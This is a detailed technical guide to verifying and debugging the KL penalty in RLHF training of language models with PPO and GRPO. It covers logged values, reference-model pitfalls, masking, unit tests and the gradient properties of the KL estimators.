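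The KL reading at step zero also can't show whether the penalty has the right sign, because the term is zero whether the code adds or subtracts it. Hugging Face's GPT-2 example, as printed, adds β times the log-ratio to the score, which would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model.

### Why a correct penalty has no force at equality

When the penalty is in the reward, the code subtracts β × 0 from every token's reward at step zero, so β does not affect the first update. When the penalty is in the loss, its effect depends on the derivative of the KL estimate with respect to the policy's log-probability. The last column uses a token with a log-ratio of 0.30, like the first token in the four-token response.

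| Estimate in the loss | Derivative | When the models agree | At a log-ratio of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k2 | log-ratio | 0 | 0.30 |
| k3 | 1 − r | 0 | 0.26 |

With k2 or k3, the first update is the same for β = 0 and β = 1, apart from numerical error. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference only once the policy has moved away from it, and the pull grows with the distance.

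With k1 in the loss, the derivative is 1 everywhere, so the penalty pushes down the probability of every token the policy sampled. These pushes cancel on average but not in a finite batch. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and the policy samples the first three times out of four. The k1 term then lowers the first token's probability, although the two models agree perfectly. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) argues that the estimates should be judged by their gradients, since an accurate KL value does not guarantee useful optimisation.

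Tied groups in GRPO are an exception when the penalty is in the reward, because the KL alone then determines the update. If rounding leaves two tied responses with sequence log-ratios of +0.2 and −0.2, and β is 0.001, their total rewards differ by only 0.0004. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, to which Lambert's code adds a small constant, and the resulting advantages are about −0.5 and +0.5, so the rounding error becomes a substantial training signal. This doesn't happen if the log-ratios are exactly zero.

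In PPO, the code computes the log-ratios once, when it collects the responses, and reuses them for every pass over the batch. All updates on the first batch therefore have no penalty, and β can't affect training until the second batch.

### A GRPO loss that prints as zero

GRPO runs often print a loss of zero at the start, even when the model is training. With one update per batch and equally weighted responses, the advantages cancel in the printed loss but not in the gradient.

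The rest of the printed loss is β times the KL, which starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the reference, so a rising loss is normal in such a run. *Why Does GRPO Loss Start at Zero and Grow During OpenR1 Training?* (Baobao Algorithm Notes) explains that the rise is compatible with gradient descent because the updates depend on the gradient of the loss, not its value.

In the forum user's log, the loss was 0.0 on all 48 lines, while the KL rose from about 0.0004 to 0.0006 and the gradient norms stayed well above zero. The KL term was present but too small to appear in the logged loss, because the trainer rounds the loss to four decimal places. At β = 0.04, the KL would have had to exceed about 0.00125 for the logged loss to be 0.0001.

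The final `train_loss`, which has no such rounding, was about 2 per cent below β times the last logged KL. They differ because `train_loss` is an average over all steps of the run, according to a reply in *[trainer] 'train_loss' different from 'loss'*. The 48 logged KL values average 0.000542, and β times that average matches the reported loss to within about 0.1 per cent. The loss therefore included the KL term at the right size, though most of that KL was probably rounding noise.

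A run with β = 0 can also print a zero loss, so the gradient norm is a better sign of whether the model is learning. At step zero, the whole norm comes from the reward because a correct k3 penalty contributes nothing to it. If the norm is also zero, the responses to each prompt may all have received the same reward. TRL logs the fraction of prompts where this happens as `frac_reward_zero_std`.

### The second reading

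A KL of zero at the start can come from a working calculation or a broken one, so the check needs a second reading after some updates. The second reading should use the same batch and code, and it should be clearly above the numerical error measured at step zero.

A few updates may not be enough to produce a measurable rise in the KL. Hugging Face recorded how far log-probabilities had moved after two epochs of training with OpenAI's original code. The mean change was 0.0047, with extremes of −0.30 and +0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.027. That standard deviation is no larger than the typical log-ratio of 0.03 in the 16-bit forum run, so you could not tell learning from rounding error in a bfloat16 reading this early. Waiting until the KL has clearly risen, or taking both readings in 32-bit, avoids this problem.

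If the second reading is still exactly zero, comparing a few of the policy's weights with their starting values shows whether the policy has changed. The weights may be the same because the rewards tied within every group or because the learning rate is still warming up from zero. If the weights have changed, the cause may be a reference model that shares them, an empty mask or a KL value that the code never fills in. A reading that has risen shows that the code can measure drift, but not that the penalty is active, since the KL also rose in Lambert's OLMo 2 run, where β was zero.

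## Comparing policy and reference log-probabilities on fixed text

A KL that starts at zero and then rises can still be wrong. The reference may be updating along with the policy but lagging behind it, or an error may affect both models equally and cancel in the log-ratio at step zero. Scoring the same saved text at intervals during the run can expose both problems if the practitioner checks each model's log-probabilities before subtracting them. Training text changes with every batch, so a change in the reference's log-probabilities there means little, but on fixed text a change can only come from the model or the scoring code.

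### Saving and scoring the text

Twenty or thirty prompts are usually enough, each with one response sampled from the starting model. The prompts should differ in length so that the trainer has to pad some of them. The file that stores the prompts and responses should hold their token IDs, the length of each prompt and the sampling temperature.

Plain text is not a safe substitute for token IDs, because tokenizing it again may produce different tokens. For example, a model may generate a word as two tokens when the tokenizer would encode it as one. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem in agent training. vLLM, a fast inference engine that many trainers use to generate responses, has a `return_token_ids` setting that returns the exact token IDs of the prompt and response.

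A short function can score one prompt and response:

```
def score(model, ids, prompt_length, temperature):
    logits = model(ids[None]).logits[0]             # one row per token
    logits = logits[:-1].float() / temperature      # row t predicts token t + 1
    logp = log_softmax(logits, dim=-1)
    logp = logp.gather(1, ids[1:, None])[:, 0]      # the token in the text
    return logp[prompt_length - 1:]                 # response tokens only
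```

For a prompt of three tokens and a response of four, the model returns seven rows of logits. The function drops the last row because it predicts the token after the end of the text. Of the other six, two predict prompt tokens and four predict response tokens. Without the shift, the code would look up each token in the row that predicts the token after it, and so would measure how likely the model is to repeat each token.

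Lambert also warns against computing the softmax first and then taking its logarithm. If a token's logit is 110 below the largest one, its probability is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number and becomes zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. For the same token, `log_softmax` returns about −110.

The function should run in evaluation mode, without gradients, on one unpadded response at a time. It should share no scoring code with the trainer, because a bug in shared code would affect both calculations. It must score the models that the trainer holds in memory, since loading the reference from disk each time would show only that the file has not changed.

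### The three comparisons

The first set of values, taken at step zero, serves as the baseline for the rest of the run.

A frozen reference gives the same log-probabilities on the fixed text at step 1,000 as at step zero, apart from numerical error. You can check this by comparing them token by token and looking at the largest difference.

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, their log-probabilities on the fixed text match at step zero and diverge as training proceeds. Once the log-probabilities differ, the policy and the reference cannot be the same model.

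Given the saved tokens, the trainer's scoring function should return the same log-probabilities as the script. The policy and the reference model need separate checks, because an error common to both would cancel in the log-ratio. Both checks should be repeated after some updates, because trainers cache some log-probabilities when they collect responses and recompute others at every step. Lambert lists using stale values as current ones among the common silent bugs. If the trainer's policy values match the script's values from an earlier step, the trainer is reading an old cache.

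For a policy that began as a copy of the reference, the changes since step zero narrow down the fault:

| Policy | Reference | Log-ratio now | Likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Non-zero | Two separate models, with a frozen reference |
| Changed | Changed identically | Zero | Shared weights, or a LoRA adapter left on |
| Changed | Changed in occasional jumps | Usually non-zero | The trainer synchronises the reference with the policy |
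| Unchanged | Unchanged | Zero | The policy has not trained, or the code scores it without its adapter |

The two cases with a zero log-ratio look the same on the KL curve. In *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user describes a PPO run that raised no errors and whose rewards varied from step to step, but the final model behaved like the starting one. Scoring fixed text during such a run would show whether the policy in memory ever changed. If it did, the next thing to check is the code that saves or reloads the model.

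### Shared and moving references

The simplest way to make the policy and reference share weights is to pass the trainer the same model object for both. Rylan Schaeffer added an error check for this to three trainers in TRL 0.11.0, including the PPO trainer of the time.

The check compares only the identities of the two objects, so it would miss a shallow copy, which in Python is a new object that holds the same weights. The "reference" log-probabilities on fixed text would then change with the policy's at the first effective update.

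If the reference is deliberately synchronised with the policy, as with TRL's `sync_ref_model`, its log-probabilities stay constant between synchronisations and jump at each one. At the default settings, each synchronisation closes 60 per cent of the gap between the reference's weights and the policy's. For small gaps, the KL is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so each synchronisation cuts it to about 16 per cent of its previous value.

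Synchronisation can make a drifting policy look stable. Suppose the policy moves a distance d in the same direction between synchronisations. The gap just before each synchronisation settles at d/0.6, or about 1.67d. After ten intervals, the policy is 10d from its starting point. The KL logged just before a synchronisation is then about 2.8 times the KL from one interval's movement, while the KL from the starting model is about 100 times the one-interval KL. The baseline file keeps the original reference's values, so comparing the policy with it still shows the growing distance.

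The logged KL is weaker evidence on this point. A reply in *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* notes that synchronising the reference would reset the KL to zero, and that the user's log shows no resets. But the log covers only about 240 steps, and TRL's current interval is 512, so a run with synchronisation on would not have reached its first reset either.

Restarting a run can also change the reference model. In *PPOTrainer + LoRA and Continued Training*, another forum thread, a user who wants to continue PPO from a checkpoint loads the policy and the reference model with the same function. The checkpoint folder holds two weight files, and the user does not know whether one of them already includes the trained adapter. If it does, the partly trained policy could become the new reference. This can be checked by scoring the saved text with the new reference before any update and comparing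 the result with the first run's baseline.

### References made from a LoRA adapter

When a trainer gets the reference log-probabilities by switching the LoRA adapter off, the policy and the reference share the same base weights and differ only in the adapter. If the adapter stays on during the reference pass, the two sets of log-probabilities will match and the KL penalty will be zero, even after the policy has changed.

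If the code leaves the adapter on while scoring the reference, it scores the policy twice, so the log-ratio stays at zero and the penalty has no effect. This fault shows up in the log-probabilities, because those of the supposed reference change whenever the adapter does. A checksum of the original weights would miss it, since those weights are frozen.

The opposite mistake is to leave the adapter off when the trainer switches back to the policy. The policy and reference then both return the original model's log-probabilities, and no gradient reaches the adapter. If the policy started with an adapter from supervised fine-tuning, the mistake is visible at step zero, because the trainer's policy log-probabilities match those of the original model instead of the fine-tuned one.

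Software around the trainer has to match the arrangement in use. Vasuk12 (2025), a contributor to Microsoft's agent-training library Agent Lightning, fixed a crash caused by a change in verl. From version 0.6.0, verl computes the reference log-probabilities in the policy's own worker process when LoRA is on. Agent Lightning still called a separate reference worker, which no longer existed, so the run crashed. A call to the wrong model would have been harder to notice, because it would have returned plausible numbers.

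According to verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, the trainer can merge the adapter into the original weights before sending them to vLLM, which speeds up generation but may lose precision. If code merges the adapter into the training copy and does not restore that copy exactly, switching the adapter off no longer gives the starting model. The reference log-probabilities on the fixed text would then shift after the first weight transfer.

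Some libraries keep the reference in a separate adapter. AgileRL's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)* lists a setting for this, `use_separate_reference_adapter`, as on by default. In that design, the comparison with the baseline checks that the optimizer does not update the reference adapter.

### Templates and tokenizers

A chat template turns a conversation into one string, with markers for each speaker's turn. If the policy's and the reference's inputs are formatted with different templates, the two models score the same response after different prompt strings. This can happen when the reference runs in a separate process with its own tokenizer.

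You can find the fault by printing the token IDs that each model receives for one saved prompt. The IDs must be identical. If the two tokenizers have different vocabularies, the same ID can stand for different text, and the log-ratio is meaningless.

The script can also cause a disagreement with the trainer. Hugging Face notes that TRL's GRPO trainer uses a patched template for some model families, such as Qwen3, when the user enables tools. A script that formats prompts with the tokenizer's own template could then score different text. Reusing token IDs saved from the trainer avoids this mismatch but also carries over any template error, so it helps to decode and read a few saved prompts, including the markers.

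### Padding and position numbers

Padding causes problems in models that give each position its own learned vector, as GPT-2 does. Huang et al.'s *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives an example with one real prompt token, two padding tokens and three response tokens. OpenAI's original code put the padding after the prompt and numbered the six positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the response continued from the prompt as if the padding were absent.

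Their reproduction puts the padding on the left and computes the position numbers from the attention mask, which marks real tokens with 1:

| | Pad | Pad | Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Running total minus mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last row gives the correct positions. Counting from 0 to 5 instead would put the four real tokens at positions 2 to 5 and change GPT-2's logits for them.

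If both models have this fault, their log-ratio is still zero at the start of training. The script detects the fault because it scores each response without padding, so the trainer's values differ from the script's on every padded prompt.

During generation, the code doesn't need to pass in positions because Hugging Face's `generate` function already adjusts them. According to a comment in the reproduction's code, generation collapsed when the code passed them in anyway. Models with rotary position encodings, which include most current ones, are less affected. These encodings depend on the distance between tokens, so shifting every token by the same number of positions changes little except rounding.

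### Temperature applied to one model

The trainer should divide both models' logits by the sampling temperature. If it divides only the policy's logits, the two models appear to differ from the start of training.

With two tokens whose logits are 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269 at temperature 1, and 0.807 and 0.193 at temperature 0.7. Scoring the policy at 0.7 and an identical reference at 1 therefore gives an apparent KL of 0.0156 nats per token. Over 1,000 such tokens, this adds up to 15.6 nats, which at β = 0.05 produces a penalty of 0.78 even though the models are identical. Flattening the policy's distribution would reduce this penalty without bringing the policy any closer to the reference.

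Running the script at temperature 1 and again at the sampling temperature, then comparing both sets of values with those from the trainer's two models, shows which temperature the trainer applies to each model. This also reveals whether the trainer omits the temperature for both models, an error that the step-zero reading can't detect.

### Log-probabilities from an inference engine

A trainer that uses vLLM can get the policy's log-probabilities from either the engine that generated the response or the training code that scores it again. The two give slightly different values even when they hold the same weights.

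*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in kernels (low-level GPU routines), summation order and numerical precision. Summation order matters because computer arithmetic rounds after each addition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the engine may store numbers in 8 bits where the trainer uses 16, and that the two use different attention implementations.

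The difference is small for most tokens but large for a few. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two sides token by token and found that the average difference in probability within a batch was small, while the largest reached 1.0, the maximum possible. The most likely token also differed between the two sides at some positions.

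The engine's sampling settings can create a much larger gap. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the engine keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover at least 90 per cent of the probability, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. This can raise a token's log-probability by up to 0.105, or as much as 105 nats over 1,000 tokens. Whether the reported values include the rescaling depends on the engine's settings. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the engine report log-probabilities under the distribution it sampled from. Those values are suitable for correcting the sampling mismatch, but comparing them with a reference scored without top-p mismeasures the gap between policy and reference.

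Both sides of the log-ratio should therefore come from the same engine, normally the trainer. If the policy's value comes from vLLM and the reference's from the trainer, then

log π_vLLM − log π_ref = (log π_trainer − log π_ref) + (log π_vLLM − log π_trainer)

Averaged over text that vLLM sampled, the last bracket is the KL divergence between the two engines' versions of the policy. It is unrelated to drift from the reference, but because it is never negative, the measured KL starts above zero even though the weights are identical. The mismatch can also distort the penalty on single tokens. If vLLM gives a token a probability near 1 and the trainer gives it 0.0001, the log-ratio is 9.2, and at β = 0.05 the policy loses 0.46 of reward on that token.

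The mixture does more damage when the penalty is in the loss. vLLM returns log-probabilities as plain numbers, unconnected to the trainer's weights. If the code uses them for the policy's side of the KL estimate, the KL term has no gradient and cannot affect the policy's updates.

The KL log-ratio can mix values from two engines by accident, because some trainers reuse vLLM's log-probabilities as the "old" log-probabilities in PPO's ratio to save a scoring pass. Code that computes the KL from the same variable then uses vLLM's values too. When vLLM generates the responses, TRL's GRPO trainer corrects the policy gradient for the mismatch by default, but this kind of correction does not fix a log-ratio that mixes the two engines' values.

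The inference engine can score the saved tokens, so its log-probabilities can be compared directly with the script's values for the policy. The typical difference should stay small throughout the run. If the engine's values match an older checkpoint, the engine has not received the latest weights.

Rounding stored data can produce a mismatch even without a second engine. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes diffusion-model code that computed log-probabilities from 32-bit samples but stored the samples in bfloat16. When the trainer scored the stored copies, the average probability ratio was about 0.99996 before any weight update. Token IDs are integers, so they are not affected, but the baseline log-probabilities should be saved in 32-bit.

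### Why the fixed-text average is not the KL

The KL is the average log-ratio over text sampled from the current policy. The saved responses came from the starting model, so their average log-ratio does not estimate the KL and should usually be negative.

In the two-token example from the first section, the log-ratios average +0.0201, the true KL, when weighted by the policy's probabilities, and −0.0204 when weighted by the reference's. The expected log-ratio on text sampled from the reference is never positive, by the same reasoning as for dropout at step zero. On human-written responses, it can be positive or negative. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes a related effect during training, when generation settings depart from pure sampling.

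The KL can be large even when the log-ratio on fixed text is small. For example, a policy may learn to open every response with a paragraph of flattery. The saved responses have no such paragraph, so their first tokens become much less likely, but their later tokens may score almost as before, and the change looks small when averaged over a long response. On the policy's own responses, every flattering sentence adds to the KL. Measuring the KL therefore requires sampling new responses from the current policy and scoring them with the same function under both models.

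## Unit tests for masks and token sums

The KL penalty can be wrong even when the log-probabilities are correct, if the mask selects the wrong positions to sum. Lambert puts wrong masking first in his list of silent implementation mistakes, which he considers the hardest bugs in this kind of training. Small tests with known answers catch many of these mistakes without a model or a GPU.

### Which positions count

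The KL penalty applies only to tokens the policy generated. In a single-turn response, these are the response tokens up to and including the end-of-text token, which the policy generates to stop. The prompt, padding and any text returned by a tool are excluded.

Many scripts use the end-of-text token as the padding token, since models such as GPT-2 have no padding token. A mask that drops all padding then also drops the real end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues advise against sharing the token, because a model fine-tuned this way doesn't learn to end a summary. In RLHF, the same mistake lets the policy change how readily it stops without being penalized. If the last token of the four-token response is the end-of-text token, dropping it cuts the sequence KL from 0.45 to 0.15.

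Using the same token for padding and end-of-text can also give the wrong score. The reward-model code that Huang and colleagues describe finds the first padding token and reads the score one position earlier. If the token is shared, the code reads the position before the end-of-text token, where the reward model was never trained to give a meaningful score. In one of their examples, the output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier.

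A mask that looks for the first end-of-text token works even if padding uses the same token:

```
def response_mask(ids, prompt_length, eos):
    is_eos = (ids[prompt_length:] == eos).long()
    keep = (is_eos.cumsum(0) - is_eos) == 0      # no earlier end-of-text token
    return concat(zeros(prompt_length), keep)
```

The attention mask can't replace the loss mask, because it also marks the prompt. In an example from *multiturn tokenization*, the attention mask marks eight of the ten positions, but the loss should use only three. The example follows a common convention and stores −100 at the excluded positions. Converting such a list directly to booleans would mark every position, because −100 is not zero.

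### How a wrong mask changes the penalty

The models also return log-probabilities at padded positions, and these values can look ordinary. For example, the GPT-2 reproduction by Huang and colleagues replaces padding with token 0, a normal vocabulary entry, before running the model. Suppose two padded positions follow the four-token response, each with a log-ratio of −0.90.

| Treatment of the padding | Sequence KL | Change in reward at β = 0.1 | Per-token KL |
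|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.45 | −0.045 | 0.1125 |
| Set to zero, but counted in the average | 0.45 | −0.045 | 0.075 |
| Included | −1.35 | +0.135 | −0.225 |

Including the padding turns a penalty of 0.045 into a bonus of 0.135. Each padded position adds 0.09 to the reward, so the policy is rewarded for writing shorter responses, which have more padding. If the two padded log-ratios were −0.225 instead, they would cancel those of the real tokens, and the log would show a KL of zero even though the policy had moved away from the reference model.

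With k3, the error has the opposite sign. At a log-ratio of −0.90, k3 is 0.56, so including the padding raises the sum from 0.104 to 1.22, which makes the penalty almost twelve times too large.

### Where the score belongs

With the penalty in the reward, a final score of 1.0 and β = 0.1, the padded response should give these values:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Padding | Padding |
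|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | −0.030 | −0.005 | +0.020 | −0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Token reward | −0.030 | −0.005 | +0.020 | 0.970 | 0 | 0 |

The total of 0.955 would be the same if the score were on the first token, so a test has to also check the score's position. Subtracting the penalty row from the token rewards should leave the score on token 4 and zero everywhere else.

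Some responses reach the length limit without an end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues give these responses a fixed score of −1 because the reward model's output is undefined for them. The score belongs on the last generated token, so the test needs a case that checks its position.

A bug report on DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF code, describes a score that lands one position too late. CZH-THU, in *Compute_rewards in PPO*, gives an example with two prompt tokens, three response tokens and three padded positions. The code adds the score of 2.5 to the position that predicts the first padding token, which the loss then masks out. The proposed fix moves it back by one position. In simplified form:

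```
rewards[j, ends[j] - 1] += score     # before: predicts a padding token
rewards[j, ends[j] - 2] += score     # after: predicts the last response token
```

The numbers in CZH-THU's report suggest that the score does reach the loss, although CZH-THU concluded that it never does. PPO's advantage estimate carries later rewards back to earlier tokens, and the three response tokens had advantages of 1.50, 1.18 and 0.95. Without the score, the last would have been negative. The calculation also carried back a KL term of 0.0037 that belonged to a padding token. The same misplacement would do more harm in code that masks the rewards before it estimates advantages, because it would delete the score and leave the policy with only the KL penalty.

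The effect of a bad reward vector can depend on the algorithm. verl's `compute_rewards` function subtracts the KL penalty without taking a mask, so any masking has to happen elsewhere. verl's PPO advantage function skips masked positions, but its GRPO function adds up the rewards at every position. If nothing masked the padding in the example, PPO would ignore the two extra values, while GRPO would use a total of 1.135 instead of 0.955.

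### Six tests

The tests below use the padded four-token response. `token_rewards` stands for the trainer's function, `pad(x, n, v)` appends n copies of v to x, and `close` compares numbers, allowing for rounding.

```
pol  = tensor([-1.20, -0.35, -2.10, -0.80, -3.00, -3.00])
ref  = tensor([-1.50, -0.40, -1.90, -1.10, -2.10, -2.10])
mask = tensor([1., 1., 1., 1., 0., 0.])
R = token_rewards                     # (policy, reference, mask, score, beta)

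# 1. Known answer
good = R(pol, ref, mask, 1.0, 0.1)
assert close(good, [-0.030, -0.005, 0.020, 0.970, 0, 0])
assert close(good.sum(), 1.0 - 0.1 * 0.45)

# 2. Values at padded positions change nothing
changed = pol.clone()
changed[4:] = -50.0
assert close(R(changed, ref, mask, 1.0, 0.1), good)

# 3. More padding changes nothing
longer = R(pad(pol, 10, -7.0), pad(ref, 10, -5.0), pad(mask, 10, 0.0), 1.0, 0.1)
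assert close(longer, pad(good, 10, 0.0))

# 4. The prompt counts for nothing; the end-of-text token counts
ids = tensor([11, 12, 13, 21, 22, 23, EOS, PAD, PAD])
assert equal(response_mask(ids, 3, EOS), [0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0])

# 5. Swapping the models flips the sign of k1
penalty = R(pol, ref, mask, 0.0, 0.1)
assert close(R(ref, pol, mask, 0.0, 0.1), -penalty)

# 6. Doubling beta doubles the penalty
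assert close(R(pol, ref, mask, 0.0, 0.2), 2 * penalty)
```

Only test 1 can detect a wrong sign. Code that rewards drift passes test 5, because swapping the models flips the sign of its output, as it does for correct code.

Test 2 is worth repeating with minus infinity in place of −50. Code that multiplies by the mask will then return NaN, because infinity times zero is undefined. Selecting the valid positions, or replacing the padded log-probabilities before the subtraction, avoids this.

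Test 4 should also run with `PAD` equal to `EOS`. In that test, the mask covers the whole sequence but the log-probabilities start at the second token, so the code has to drop the mask's first entry to align them. If it drops the last entry instead, it leaves out the first response token and counts the first padding token.

A penalty that stays the same in test 6 suggests that the function doesn't use the β passed to it. If the penalty quadruples, the code multiplies by β twice.

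When the penalty is in the loss, the same inputs can test the KL function directly. For k3, the sum should be 0.104 and the average 0.026. Swapping the models changes the k3 sum to 0.120, so test 1 also detects arguments in the wrong order. k2 gives the same value in either order.

Libraries need such tests too. In April 2026, verl (2026) merged a fix for an error that its KL function raised for options such as `k3+`, a version of k3 that uses the gradient of k2. The fix added regression tests that compare the function's values with those of the basic estimates.

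### Conversations with tools

In agent training, one "response" may contain several turns with tool results between them. Taosheng-ty reports in *feat*, a proposed change to a training library, that tool results make up about 97 per cent of the response in such runs. If the code sets those positions to zero but still divides by the full length, the per-token KL is about 3 per cent of its true value. If the code includes the tool results, most of the sum comes from text that the policy didn't write, where the average log-ratio can have either sign.

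Each turn usually has its own end marker, so a mask that stops at the first one covers only the first turn. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes building the mask as the conversation grows. Whenever the model writes a message, the code formats the conversation once without the message and once with it. It then tokenizes the difference between the two strings, so that only the model's own tokens enter the loss mask.

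Other code retokenizes the whole conversation after each tool call. If any tokens change, the gradient applies to a sequence that the model never sampled, according to Hugging Face's *Agentic RL*. A mask from the original tokens may then also mark the wrong positions.

An option to exclude tool text may not be enough. PyTorch's KL code has an `assistant_only` setting, but according to a comment beside it, the assistant mask "will often be None", in which case the code uses a fallback. To see what the trainer counted, you can decode the tokens where the mask is 1 in a real batch. They should contain only the model's messages and end markers. According to Hugging Face, `completions/mean_length` in TRL's GRPO trainer excludes tool tokens, so it should match the average number of ones in the mask per response.

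The six tests need one more case for agents, with masked positions in the middle of the response. Moving the two masked log-ratios of −0.90 between tokens 2 and 3 should still give a sequence KL of 0.45. The advantages need the same check. In verl's code for REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the running total of future rewards resets to zero at every masked position. This is correct after the end of a response, but at a masked tool result it would keep the final score and later KL penalties from reaching the tokens before it.

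### Summing and averaging

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, most code sums the log-ratios over tokens, so longer responses get a larger penalty at the same per-token KL. At 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for a 100-token response and 0.5 for a 1,000-token response. The reward model's score usually doesn't grow with length, so a β that has little effect on short responses can make the penalty outweigh the score on long ones. If the code averages instead, the penalty is 0.0005 for both responses, and β would have to be 50 to restore the 0.5 penalty on the longer one.

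When the KL penalty is in the loss, the code also has to combine the penalties from responses of different lengths, and verl has four ways to do this. The table applies each one to a 100-token response with a k3 of 0.01 per token and a 300-token response with a k3 of 0.03 per token, both padded to 500 positions.

| verl setting | Calculation | KL term before β |
|---|---|---|
| `token-mean` | (1 + 9) / 400 | 0.025 |
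| `seq-mean-token-mean` | (0.01 + 0.03) / 2 | 0.020 |
| `seq-mean-token-sum` | (1 + 9) / 2 | 5 |
| `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | 5 / 500 | 0.010 |

By default, the last setting divides by the padded length. Padding the same responses to 1,000 positions would halve the result to 0.005, so test 3 would fail if adapted to check the loss. verl's documentation recommends setting a constant divisor to keep the scale the same throughout training.

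These values differ by a factor of up to 500, but the penalty's strength relative to the reward can stay the same. TRL's GRPO trainer adds β times the KL to each token's loss, alongside the advantage term, before averaging, so its `loss_type` setting rescales both. The setting also changes the balance between long and short responses. The original GRPO formula divides by each response's length, so a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response. The `dapo` setting removes this difference.

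The KL penalty's strength relative to the policy loss changes if the code aggregates the two terms over tokens differently. If it sums the policy loss over a 1,000-token response but averages the KL, the penalty is 1,000 times weaker than if it summed both. A unit test can catch this by setting both terms to 1 at every position, with β at 1, and checking that the code aggregates them to the same value.

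### Normalising after the penalty

Some PPO code rescales the rewards after adding the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues describe how OpenAI's original code did this for each minibatch. It subtracted the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation and added the mean back, a step known as reward whitening.

If the four-token response were the whole minibatch, its mean token reward would be 0.239 and the standard deviation 0.423. Whitening would change the rewards from −0.030, −0.005, 0.020 and 0.970 to −0.397, −0.338, −0.279 and 1.969. The total would still be 0.955 because the code restores the mean, but the differences between tokens would be 2.4 times as large. A token with no KL penalty would receive −0.33 instead of 0.

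In this example, whitening adds a negative reward to every ordinary token, which could encourage shorter responses. Huang and colleagues found that summaries were shorter with reward whitening and that their GPT judge preferred them less often. The difference in preference largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length. Their experiment didn't establish why the summaries became shorter.

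Whitening can also undo a correct mask. The whitening function that Huang and colleagues publish averages over every position it receives. If it receives all six positions of the padded response, the padded rewards change from 0 to −0.28. Tests 2 and 3 should therefore run again on the whitened rewards.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also rescales the KL penalty when the penalty is in the reward. A 0.01 difference in KL penalty between two responses becomes a 0.02 difference in advantage if the group's standard deviation is 0.5, and a 0.2 difference if it is 0.05. The penalty therefore has more influence on prompts whose responses earn similar scores. The trade-off between score and KL within a group stays the same because the division applies to both.

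When the KL penalty is in the loss, GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation but does not rescale the KL term, so doubling every reward no longer halves the penalty's relative weight. Setting TRL's `scale_rewards` to False removes the division, which can make the same β much stronger or weaker relative to the reward. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the advantages become ten times smaller and the penalty's relative weight becomes ten times larger.

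## Testing that the penalty pulls the policy back

A KL term can have the right value on every token, be logged correctly and enter the objective with the right sign, and still not restrain the policy. Training follows the objective's gradient, and the gradient of an accurate KL estimate can average to zero or push the policy away from the reference. Two ways to detect this are to average the penalty's gradient over many samples and to train on the penalty alone and measure whether the KL falls.

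### The two parts of the gradient

The KL is an average over responses that the policy samples. When the policy's weights change, the policy samples each response more or less often, and the log-ratio of each response changes too. For any estimate f(y) of the KL, the product rule therefore gives a gradient with two parts:

∇ E[f(y)] = E[ f(y) · ∇ log π(y) ] + E[ ∇f(y) ]

The first part comes from the sampling and the second from the formula for the estimate.

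If the penalty is in the loss, the code computes only the second part of the gradient, because the tokens are already sampled and automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step. If the penalty is in the reward, the code computes only the first part, because it treats the estimate as a fixed number that multiplies ∇ log π. Shah and colleagues point out that either part alone is generally the wrong gradient.

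For k1, the second part is zero. The reference's log-probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient of log π − log π_ref is just ∇ log π. Its average over the policy's samples is

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The reference has also dropped out of the calculation, so k1 in the loss gives the same gradient whichever reference the code loads. k1 works in the reward because the first part contains the whole KL gradient.

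Differentiating k2 gives the log-ratio times ∇ log π, the same term that k1 contributes when it is in the reward. The gradient of k2 is therefore an unbiased estimate of the KL's gradient, even though k2 itself is a biased estimate of the KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for k1 and k2.

### A two-outcome example

Suppose there are only two possible responses. The policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. The only parameter is the logit of the first response, so a positive gradient means that gradient descent lowers the first response's probability and brings the policy back towards the reference.

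| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Derivative of log π | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| k1 (log-ratio) | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 |
| Derivative of k3 with respect to log π | 0.375 | −1.5 |

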